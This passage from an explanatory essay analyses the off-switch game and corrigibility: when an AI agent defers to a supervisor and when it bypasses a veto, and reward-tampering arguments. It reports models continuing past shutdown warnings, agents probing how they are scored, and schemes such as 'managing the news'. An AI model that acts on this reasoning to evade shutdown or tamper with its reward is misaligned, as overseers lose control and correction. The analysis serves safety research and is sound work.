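Deferring is therefore worth 40.5 − 41e. Booking at once is still worth 40, so Rob books without asking if e exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The same steps show that, in general, deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL. An agent that would otherwise act does better by deferring only if e is below L/(G + L). The less confident Rob, with G at 18 and L at 8, would keep asking as long as Alice was wrong less than about 31% of the time. A Rob with a range from −1 to 99 would stop asking if she was wrong more than about once in 10,000 answers. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a confident enough agent won't defer.

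Neth doubts that developers could solve this by making the agent assume that people's answers are always right, because an agent with such a poor understanding of people would do badly at many real tasks. His example is the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and often lie.

### Wanting the answer without obeying it

Rob meets every condition of Good's theorem, so it should never mind hearing from Alice for free. It can still refuse to defer, because an agent that defers gives up the option to go ahead after hearing no. If it only learned the answer, it would choose from the same options as before.

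Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. Rob will hear yes with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 88.4%, and no with probability 11.6%. After a no, the chance that she would actually like the hotel is 0.018/0.116, or about 15.5%. Booking after a no is still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, because she would gain far more from a hotel she liked (45) than she would lose from one she didn't (5).

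| Rob's plan | After a yes | After a no | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | Not applicable | Not applicable | 40 |
| Defer | Book | Don't book | 39.68 |
| Learn, then choose | Book | Book anyway | 40 |

Here Rob would accept Alice's answer if it were free but would pay nothing for it, because Rob books the room either way. With one more option, Rob could want the answer and still disobey it. Suppose Rob can also book a refundable room, which costs 3 more and which Alice can cancel on arrival if she doesn't like it. Without asking, Rob would book the ordinary room, which is worth 40, over the refundable one, which is worth 37.5. If Alice says no, the refundable room is worth about 4.0 and the ordinary one 2.8, so Rob would book the refundable room despite her answer. Asking first is now worth about 40.14, so Rob would pay up to 0.14 for her answer.

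An agent that asks a lot of questions may therefore be no easier to stop than one that asks none. An assessor has to find out what the agent can still do after the supervisor says no. If a coding agent's delete command won't run without the supervisor's approval, then asking for approval is deferring. If the agent asks in a chat window and can run the command either way, it is only learning. Neth adds that when the answer takes effect automatically, the agent may refuse to ask because the answer could be wrong. When the agent is free to ignore the answer, the risk of being misled is no reason to avoid asking, but the agent may still avoid it out of information aversion.

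Language models have also kept working after learning that they were supposed to stop. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that the original prompt gave the models a task and no reason to see the shutdown as more than an interruption. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. All of these models are now old, and continuing with math problems harms nobody. The drop for o3 and GPT-5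 suggests that they had mostly been unsure which instruction took priority, which developers can fix by telling them, though Grok 4 often continued even after being told to comply.

### Which mistakes give an agent reason not to ask

Neth uses one error rate for both kinds of mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separate them. They show that the machine's best move depends on five numbers:

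- the probability that the act is good for the human
- its average benefit if it is good
- its average harm if it is bad
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is good
- the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad.

The first three numbers give G and L. Let x be the chance that she refuses a good act and y the chance that she approves a bad one. Acting is worth G − L, as before, and deferring is worth (1 − x)G − yL. Acting is therefore better than deferring exactly when:

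xG > (1 − y)L

The left side is what the machine expects to lose through her wrong refusals, and the right side is the harm it expects her correct refusals to prevent. (As printed, the theorem uses her chance of being right about a bad act where it needs her chance of being wrong. The proof has the correct term.)

For the confident Rob, G is 81 times as large as L, so wrong refusals matter far more than wrong approvals. If Alice approves everything, x is 0 and y is 1, deferring is worth 40, and Rob loses nothing by asking. If she catches every bad booking but also refuses 2% of the good ones, deferring is worth 39.69, so Rob would rather not ask. An agent like this has a reason to bypass a careful supervisor but not a careless one. An assessor who sees an agent submit every plan to someone who never refuses therefore learns very little about whether it would defer to someone who sometimes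 refuses.

*Human Control* (2023) includes a similar condition in its proof that an agent of this kind will shut down when it should. The human must never request a shutdown that isn't needed.

It also matters whether people make their mistakes over large stakes or small ones. *The Off-Switch Game* considers a human who allows an act with probability:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

She makes more mistakes when β is larger. If U is zero, she allows the act half the time. If U equals β, she allows it 73% of the time, and if U is five times β, over 99% of the time. So nearly all her mistakes happen when allowing the act and stopping it are about equally good, and these mistakes do little harm.

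Suppose Alice is still wrong in 2% of cases, but only when little is at stake for her. Her wrong refusals all concern hotels worth less than 1.8 to her, and the bookings she wrongly approves would each leave her worse off by less than 0.2. Deferring is then worth about 40.48, and Rob should ask. When her mistakes were just as likely at large stakes as at small ones, the same 2% rate made Rob book without asking. The formulas from Wängberg and colleagues hold only if the size of the stakes doesn't affect how often she is wrong, although their paper presents its five numbers as sufficient for any pattern of human error. That assumption fits errors such as a garbled line or a misread sign, but not those of a person hesitating between two similar hotels.

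For a machine whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², *The Off-Switch Game* combines these considerations in one formula. The advantage of deferring over the next best option is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast the human's probability of allowing the act rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because her decisions follow her interests, and this gain grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random.

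The paper's simulations show why making machines as uncertain as possible is a bad idea. A machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants has a stronger reason to ask, but it produces less value for the human because it can't tell which act to propose. The loss is greater when it has more acts to choose from.

### A machine that learns preferences from choices

In the original game, the machine's uncertainty about U is given at the start. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a stage in which the machine learns. The human first sends it a message listing choices she has made, such as preferring one risotto recipe to another. The machine uses these choices to estimate her utilities, then decides whether to go ahead with a new recipe, stay with the old one or let her decide. They also object that Wängberg and colleagues represent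 an irrational human as someone who tries to minimize her own utility, which they consider an unrealistic model of human error.

Their results fall into four cases.

| | Machine is certain of her utilities | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **She never errs** | Deferring is never worse than the alternatives | Deferring is always best |
| **She sometimes errs** | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the uncertainty is large enough compared with her errors |

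In 1,000 simulations, each with a message of 30 noisy preferences, a machine that worked from a single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred. Machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated it. The top left case also holds only if asking places no burden on the human. If it places any, a machine that is certain never defers, even to someone who never errs.

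Some of a person's apparent mistakes may come from how the machine asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same three researchers, considers a person who can't compare two options, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more honest. If she has to pick one anyway, she may pick differently on different days. This looks like error to the machine, so it has less reason to defer to her. Developers often train language models on people's forced choices between two answers. Letting people say that they can't compare the answers would avoid teaching the machine that they are unreliable.

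### Obeying people who make mistakes

An agent that defers to every order will also carry out the mistaken ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

In their model, a human gives an order at each step, and the machine can follow it or do something else. The machine treats all her orders so far as evidence about her preferences, then takes the best action given that evidence. They prove that, on average, such a machine never does worse for her than one that obeys blindly. It always obeys if and only if she never errs. If she does err, it eventually learns her preferences well enough to follow only her correct orders.

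These proofs assume that the machine has the right model of what its supervisor could want. Suppose the coding agent thinks its supervisor cares only about disk space and search speed. Keeping the records scores 0 on both, moving them to cheaper storage scores 1, and deleting them scores 2. If she values space and speed, deletion is best, and if she dislikes them, keeping the records is best. No combination of weights makes cheaper storage the best choice, so the agent won't follow an order to use it, however often she repeats the order. The agent's model leaves out what she cares about, which is having the records if an auditor asks.

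In simulations by Milli and colleagues, machines that missed some of what the human cared about were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than machines that always obeyed. Machines that took irrelevant considerations into account were more obedient than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure what matters to people should therefore include too much in the machine's model of them rather than too little.

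The researchers also tested a way for the machine to detect that it was missing considerations. It obeyed its first ten orders whether or not it agreed with them. For each one, it checked whether it would have chosen the same act if that order were its only evidence. If it often would have chosen differently, it was probably missing something, so it went on obeying. A machine using this check did better than the standard one when considerations were missing, and just as well when none were. The check relies on a machine that picks whichever preferences make the human's orders most likely and ignores its own prior. Such a machine initially tends to treat her orders as right, and it acts the same even if it misjudges how often she errs.

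### A machine with a mistake in its goal

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this selective obedience is desirable or a flaw. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that it is a flaw. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learns a human's goals while helping her, and the off-switch game is built on this framework. An off switch is most useful when something has gone wrong inside the machine, a case the theorems exclude by assumption.

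In Carey's example, a machine can take a risky act or a safe one worth 1. The risky act is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and she knows which. But there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the −50 as 54. A machine with this error values the risky act at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes the risky act whatever she tells it. It does this even though her instructions can still teach it which case it is in.

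The faulty machine meets the bad case 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no way of instructing the machine gives her a positive expected result. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the machine is built to shut down on command, she can order the safe act and then a shutdown. She gets 1 if the machine is working and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the switch works, it will, and she can again expect a loss.

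Carey also found a gap in the check that Milli and colleagues proposed. Suppose a machine can't tell two acts apart, and one of them is shutting down. Every order the human gives looks to it like an order for the same act, so it concludes that it understands her perfectly and stops obeying. From then on it always does the other act, so it never shuts down. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple piece of code that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole machine being free of serious errors.

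The two papers are closer than the debate suggests. Milli and colleagues think machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now because their models of people will be wrong. Carey argues that a machine can also be wrong in ways its own checks can't find.

### Should an agent defer to people who are often wrong?

A referee objected to Neth that perhaps Rob shouldn't always defer to Alice if it isn't sure of learning her real preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* has a similar case, in which a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool with no adult, and nobody would want it to offer the child an off switch.

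Neth agrees that Rob is acting rationally and that its reasoning looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable, but the reasoning can look very bad if the prior is strange. Developers find it hard to write down a goal that captures what people want, and the off-switch game was supposed to give them a machine that would defer without one. But once answers can be wrong, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over human preferences, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct goal.

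In the hotel example, much can depend on Rob's prior. Suppose Rob thinks the range is −10 to 90, and Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. Rob then estimates that booking without asking gains 0.32 over deferring. But if the developers have better evidence and the right range is −40 to 60, deferring is worth 17.48 and booking is worth 10, so Alice loses 7.48 on average when Rob books without asking. Even a 5% chance that the developers' range is right would make deferring better overall. In this example, at least, the loss from deferring too much is small compared with the loss from deferring too little, which supports the advice to err on the side of obedience.

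An agent that weighed that 5% chance properly would defer without being told to. But the possibilities Rob considers may not include the developers' range at all. Carey argues that, to be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that no machine could do the necessary calculations. So the objection is right about a toddler, whose judgment the car has excellent grounds to discount, but it doesn't justify letting an agent discount its own supervisors based on a prior that nobody has checked.

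Neth argues that even if the failures are rare, one may be enough to do lasting harm when the act is irreversible. He borrows Russell's example of a machine that is confident in a plan to stop climate change, carries it out without asking, and turns the sky permanently orange. He also sees no good reason to expect failures to be rare, because people give misleading signals about their preferences all the time.

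All of this concerns agents that defer because they are uncertain. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the machine chooses between acting alone and asking, and learns from rewards when to ask, without needing built-in doubt about what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar argument by Christiano that training could plausibly make deference stable by rewarding it and penalizing shutdown avoidance. A language model might therefore stop when told to even when it is confident that its supervisor is wrong. An assessor can test for this by giving the model strong evidence that an act is good, having the supervisor refuse permission, and leaving the model able to go ahead.

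## Finding out what each side knows and where else the agent could look

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn what the human prefers only by waiting for her decision. *The Off-Switch Game* calls this an important limitation. If the machine has other sources of information, it may do better to disable the switch, consult them and decide for itself. An assessor who expects an agent to defer therefore needs to know what else the agent can read and how much of the situation its supervisor can see.

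### When the human is not the only source

Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 10% of the time. For the less confident Rob, with G at 18 and L at 8, deferring is worth 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 8 = 15.4 and booking at once is worth 10, so he defers. Now suppose Rob can read Alice's old travel reviews, which indicate whether she would like the hotel and are wrong only 5% of the time. Her errors are independent of those in the reviews.

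| Rob's plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 |
| Let Alice decide | 15.4 |
| Read the reviews, propose the hotel only if they favor it, and let Alice decide | 15.35 |
| Bypass Alice, read the reviews, then decide | 16.7 |
| Read the reviews, hear Alice's answer, then decide | 16.75 |

Rob gains 1.3 by getting around Alice's veto. Her answer would still help, but it adds only 0.05, and only if Rob can overrule it. With these kinds of errors, a free source is worth more to Rob than her veto whenever its error rate is lower than hers. If Alice never erred, deferring to her would be worth 18, and no other source could improve on that.

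The error rates here are Rob's own estimates. If the reviews were really wrong 20% of the time, bypassing Alice would be worth 12.8, so she would lose 2.6 on average because Rob trusted the reviews too much. An agent that has read a lot about people in general could easily make this mistake about a particular person.

### When the agent expects to learn nothing more from people

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the point further in an argument he calls the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent is unsure of its goal and knows that it can learn about the goal from people. It does better to observe them, learn everything it expects them to teach it, and then pursue its best estimate of the goal than to obey them indefinitely. Once it has learned all it expects to, it gets no information from an order to stop that it hasn't already taken into account.

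An agent can stop deferring to a person while it is still uncertain about what she wants. *The Off-Switch Game* mentions a standard result that an agent with no way to learn more about its goal acts as if it had replaced its uncertainty with the average. Suppose Rob thinks there is an 80% chance that Alice would gain 50 from a hotel booking and a 20% chance that she would lose 50. Booking without asking is worth 30 on average. If she would answer correctly, deferring to her is worth 40. But if Rob has concluded from years of watching her that she now turns down one booking in ten at random and accepts the rest, deferring is worth only 27. Rob then books without asking, although it is just as unsure as before whether she would like the hotel.

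An agent that has nothing left to learn about what people want would still need stopping if its list of possible goals didn't include the right one, contrary to a common reply. Carey's machine with a sign error would also run out of things to learn, and it would have the wrong goal.

A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game* suggests a better reply. A machine could know a person's preferences exactly but lack a fact that she knows, and so choose something she can see would be disastrous. The coding agent's supervisor might know that auditors are coming tomorrow. But if she can tell the agent, it can take that into account and still decide for itself. The footnote therefore gives the agent a reason to obey only when it has no way to get the information except through her refusal.

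An agent that defers only to learn stops deferring once it expects to lose more by waiting than it would gain from what people could still teach it. It can reach that point even if it never finishes learning because people's preferences change and new kinds of acts raise new questions. Yudkowsky's argument therefore looks sound for this kind of agent, but it doesn't apply to one that training has made deferential for some other reason.

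### When each side sees only part of the situation

The fact about the auditors is something the human knows and the machine doesn't. The machine may also know things that she doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study the case where each knows something the other doesn't. The state of the world is random, and the human and her AI assistant each make a private observation of it. The assistant then has the same three moves as the machine in the original game. Both players receive the same payoff, both are rational, and waiting carries no penalty.

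If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, she can make every decision at least as well as it could, so the assistant always waits in at least one of the best joint plans. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never waits in at least one of the best plans. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the full state.

The problem is less simple when each side knows something the other doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

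| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Asking about legacy code is a mistake because a user on version 1.0 would refuse it, not knowing that it would work.

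If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she would always decide correctly. The average payoff would rise to 2, and the assistant could wait every time. The payoff would also be 2 if she told the assistant her version and it never waited, so the assistant has a reason to defer only when the information goes to her.

### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less as its user learns more. Their next example has three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, and all six combinations are equally likely.

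| Payoff from running the code | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

At first the user knows only the first digit of her version. If that digit is 1, either kind of code would do harm on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The assistant's best policy is to wait every time, which gives an average payoff of 6/6 = 1.

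Now suppose she can see the full version number, and the assistant has code A. When she refused everything on version 1, waiting prevented a loss of 2 on version 1.1 but gave up a gain of 1 on version 1.0. Now she agrees on 1.1, because code B works well there, but still refuses on 1.0, where code B would be a disaster. Waiting with code A therefore gives up the gain without preventing the loss, so the assistant runs code A without asking and waits only when it has code B. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. It would be about 1.17 if the assistant still waited every time.

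Giving the assistant less information can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant can see how many bugs a program has, and the user knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The assistant's attempt to fix the bugs always helps a novice. For an expert, it is worth −4 if there are few bugs, −1 if there are some and 2 if there are many. An assistant that can tell all three apart acts alone only when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, because an expert would refuse in both if asked. Her refusal would avoid a loss of 1 but give up an equally likely gain of 2.

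Even a better channel for messages can reduce deference. An assistant that can report everything it sees can always defer. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing it one more possible message, when it still can't report everything, may take it from always waiting to almost never waiting. (In their example as printed, always waiting remains tied for best. Raising one payoff slightly makes the result hold.)

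In these examples the assistant acts alone because that is best for both it and the user, so they don't show that it is working against her. Better information never lowers the payoff that the two can achieve together. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff may leave out some of what the user cares about, in which case an assistant that avoids her veto to raise the payoff is still a concern. Their results cover only a single round and leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

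More information can also lead the user to worse decisions if she relies only on her own observation and doesn't consider why the assistant chose to wait. The assistant may then have a reason to keep her less informed, which is more worrying for oversight. An assessor should write down what each side can see before recommending that a supervisor get more data or an agent get less. Letting the agent report everything relevant is safer than either change, if its reports are honest.

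### When the agent expects to be overruled

So far, each side has been given its information. If the agent has to look for it instead, the supervisor's knowledge may affect whether the agent does. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this for human organizations in 1997, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the result to AI. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to put one's choice into effect, from real authority, the ability to do so in practice. An agent has less reason to investigate if its supervisor has both the right to overrule it and the information she needs to use that right. She may get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed herself, because the agent can then count on her not to interfere.

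Suppose the coding agent loses 4 units of utility by investigating to find its preferred way of cleaning up the database, and gains 10 if the company adopts it. If its supervisor overrules it half the time, investigating is worth 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1. If she overrules it 70% of the time, investigating is worth 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1, and the agent doesn't look because it doesn't expect to be able to use what it finds. She might mistake this for indifference to the facts.

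Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an agent's behavior may depend on what it thinks its supervisor knows, as well as on how often she has stepped in before. They call such lessons speculative because they concern AI systems that would act strategically to keep their goals or avoid shutdown. The effect also depends on the agent and the principal wanting different things. If they want the same thing, a well-informed supervisor may still make some of the agent's research unnecessary, but she has less reason to regret that. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some standard learning agents ignore the possibility that someone will override their actions, so the prospect of being overruled would not change what they do.

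Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider whether an agent's willingness to ask for human input could show that it shares human goals. An agent loses more by being overruled when its goals differ from its supervisor's, so a misaligned agent should be less willing to ask. An assessor should look at which decisions the agent brings to its supervisor, not just how many, because a misaligned agent could ask often about matters where it already agrees with the supervisor or little is at stake, and go ahead with the rest without asking.

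### Why an agent might investigate its own score

An agent may also look for information about how its work is scored. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from rewards would seek this information, with disastrous results.

They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent could explain its past rewards with what they call the distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or the proximal model, in which it is the number the camera sees. Since the two numbers have always been the same, both models fit the data perfectly. We want the agent to believe the distal model, because it would then try to improve the world.

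Michael Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates the paper's six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how an unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty "is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning" and to act rationally on that understanding.
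3. It is not likely to have a large built-in bias toward the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. The cost of an experiment to tell the models apart "is small according to both", and such experiments are possible.
5. If no theoretical argument could conceivably rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

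An advanced agent can satisfy the second premise without investigating everything. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of an agent that cares only about its next five rewards and thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other. That agent should not bother to test them. The words "according to both" in the fourth premise matter because the agent doesn't yet know which model is right, so both models must predict that it would lose little by experimenting.

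This example puts numbers on the second and fourth premises. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8, and an agent that controlled what the camera sees could get a reward of 1 every time. The agent gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, and would lose 0.5 in reward by running an experiment. The expected gain from the experiment is 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.002 for each future reward the agent cares about, so it exceeds the loss if the agent cares about more than 250 of them.

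An experiment that separated the two numbers would support the proximal model, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. The agent would then have a reason to control what the camera sees and to stop anyone from interfering. According to the last two premises, it could probably succeed. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, concludes that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. The first four premises are enough to predict that an agent would investigate its score.

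### Objections to the argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a trained agent does not aim for reward. In his view, developers use reward to select some behaviors over others, and the resulting agent may care about the task and never think about the reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few plays of each game to find out what raises the score. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned to do this in games would at least consider doing it elsewhere.

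This shows that a very capable agent must be able to investigate how it is scored. It is weaker evidence that the agent would value the score above the task, since a player can study the scoring just to learn what the game is about. Agents less advanced than those in the argument already try to find out how they are scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their most common reason for joining was to learn how their work was scored.

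Cohen accepts that the third premise fails for some agents. For an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that records wins. But Cohen expects most economically useful agents to need a detailed model of the real world anyway, including the machines that deliver their rewards. Such agents would need little extra work to represent the proximal model.

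Whether an agent gains by interfering with its reward also depends on how developers build it. In one design from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing from changing that function. Cohen replies that the agent could still gain by tampering with the observations that go into the function. He adds that the paper's remedy for this requires a known environment, and nobody can write a complete model of the real world for an agent.

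The fourth premise seems the easiest for overseers to affect. Cohen thinks an advanced agent has so many possible actions that the burden of proof is on anyone who says it can't experiment without giving up much reward. But the agent will expect to give up little only if it thinks it is unlikely to be shut down for experimenting. In the camera example, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will notice the experiment and shut the agent down for good. The agent then expects to lose 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for each future reward, four times what it expects to gain from the experiment. Caring about more future rewards doesn't make the experiment worthwhile, because it increases the expected loss and gain by the same factor.

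Cohen also treats the premises as uncertain. He gives a 40% chance that the second premise fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents whose developers take no special care to avoid the problem, and a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them. He describes these estimates as deliberately optimistic.

Monitoring also works less well on an agent that thinks the proximal model is more likely to be true. If the agent gave it a probability of 10% instead of 1%, the experiment would be worth 0.02 for each future reward, and the agent would run it despite the risk of being caught. The chance of being caught would have to rise above 2.5% to deter it.

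## Choosing a design that changes what the agent wants to know

Monitoring can deter an agent from investigating its score, but it doesn't change how valuable that information is to the agent. Designers can also change that value, by building an agent that gains nothing from learning certain facts or is worse off for learning them. An assessor can compare such designs by considering how much each agent would give up to learn about its own shutdown, correction or goal.

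Suppose the coding agent can do a quick cleanup, worth 6, or start a migration, worth 10 if the agent is still running tomorrow and nothing if its overseers shut it down tonight. It puts the chance of a shutdown at 50%. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer does the cleanup, because the migration is worth only 5 on average. If it knew whether the shutdown was coming, it could always pick the better job and would expect 8, so it would give up as much as 2 to find out. It would give up as much as 4 to disable the shutdown button, because it could then count on 10. Designs that remove the motive to disable the button often also remove the motive to find out about the shutdown.

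### Values that affect what an agent will learn

An agent that learns its values while it operates already has some values, and these can make it unwilling to learn more. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives an example based on a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It has time to bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which it should value.

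If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the answer favors. A badly designed agent judges the results by its present values, which give each goal a weight of 0.5. The cake is then worth 0.5 and the deaths 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average, and the agent would give up as much as 0.5 in value to avoid the question. A better agent judges each result by the values it will hold after hearing the answer. The cake is then worth 1 and the deaths 3, so asking is worth 2 on average, and this agent would give up as much as 0.5 to ask.

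The better agent can still be biased. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", but its values stay divided until it hears them say so. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5. If cakes were the easy option, and the choice were between three cakes and one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up as much as 1.5 in value to hear the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct utility function. For every u, every act a and every fact h:

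E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

The right side is the probability the agent now assigns to u being correct, given h. The left side is the probability it expects to assign after doing a, again given h. An agent that meets the condition can't shift its own values in a direction it can predict. If it knows the programmers will say "cake", it must value cake already, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet. The first step in the proof of Good's theorem uses the same rule for ordinary beliefs.

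The condition has to hold given every fact, because some messages mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. It expects to make three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to say that the right values are the harder ones to satisfy, the agent will make only one item after hearing it, worth 1. The agent would therefore rather not hear the message, even though it makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right overall.

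An agent that meets the condition, and judges its future acts by its future values, would give up exactly as much to learn about its goal as it expects to gain from better decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent in general and thought the condition might be too strict to be useful. Giving the agent an added preference for learning values would violate the condition, because the agent might then avoid anyone likely to talk it out of a value it had already learned.

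*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies a similar idea to a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. The robot earns 1 point for serving a customer who has a wristband, loses 1 for serving one who doesn't, and loses 1 for asking to see identification. It gives everyone a wristband, so a customer's real age hardly affects its reward. The paper's remedy bases the reward for drinks on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked. The robot can't influence that, so the customer's age now affects its reward. Customers look their age two-thirds of the time, so knowing their real age is worth about a third of a point. The robot still won't ask for identification if asking loses it 1 point, but it would if asking lost it 0.2.

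None of this helps if the agent is wrong about what counts as evidence about its values. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction, whatever produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Compensating the agent for being shut down

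Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, leaves the agent's beliefs alone and adjusts its payoffs. Soares and his co-authors study a version in which the agent acts, its overseers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Uₙ is the utility function for its normal task, and Uₛ is one that rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes:

- Uₙ, if nobody presses the button
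- Uₛ + f(a), if somebody does

The compensating term depends on a, the agent's first act:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed, a] − E[Uₛ | pressed, a]

The first part of f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected without the shutdown. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. Once someone has pressed it, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it does best by shutting down.

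Suppose the coding agent earns 3 for shutting down properly. Starting the migration earns it 10 without a shutdown and 3 + (10 − 3) = 10 with one, while doing the cleanup earns it 6 either way. So it starts the migration, and it wouldn't give up anything to disable the button or to press it.

The agent also gains nothing from news about the button. Soares and colleagues prove that before the overseers decide, such an agent acts exactly as if it were sure they won't press the button. It would start the migration even if it learned that a shutdown was 99% likely. The overseers are worse off as a result, because at a 50% chance of shutdown they get 5 on average from the migration, when they would have got 6 from the cleanup and 8 from a well-informed choice.

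The agent may still want other information because of the button. In another example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss will bring the agent 10 or 0. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects 5. But if it builds a small arm that presses the button after an unlucky toss, the button stays unpressed only when the agent wins, so the agent values this plan at 10. It would give up as much as 5 for a device that reads the coin and presses the button. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news.

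Armstrong extends the method to changes of goal by adding a compensating term that makes the agent neutral about the change. Suppose the overseers will switch the coding agent's goal tomorrow from freeing disk space to preserving records. The agent would give up nothing to find this out. Even if it knew, it would delete the records today for the smallest gain in space. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now.

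### Preferences only between lives of the same length

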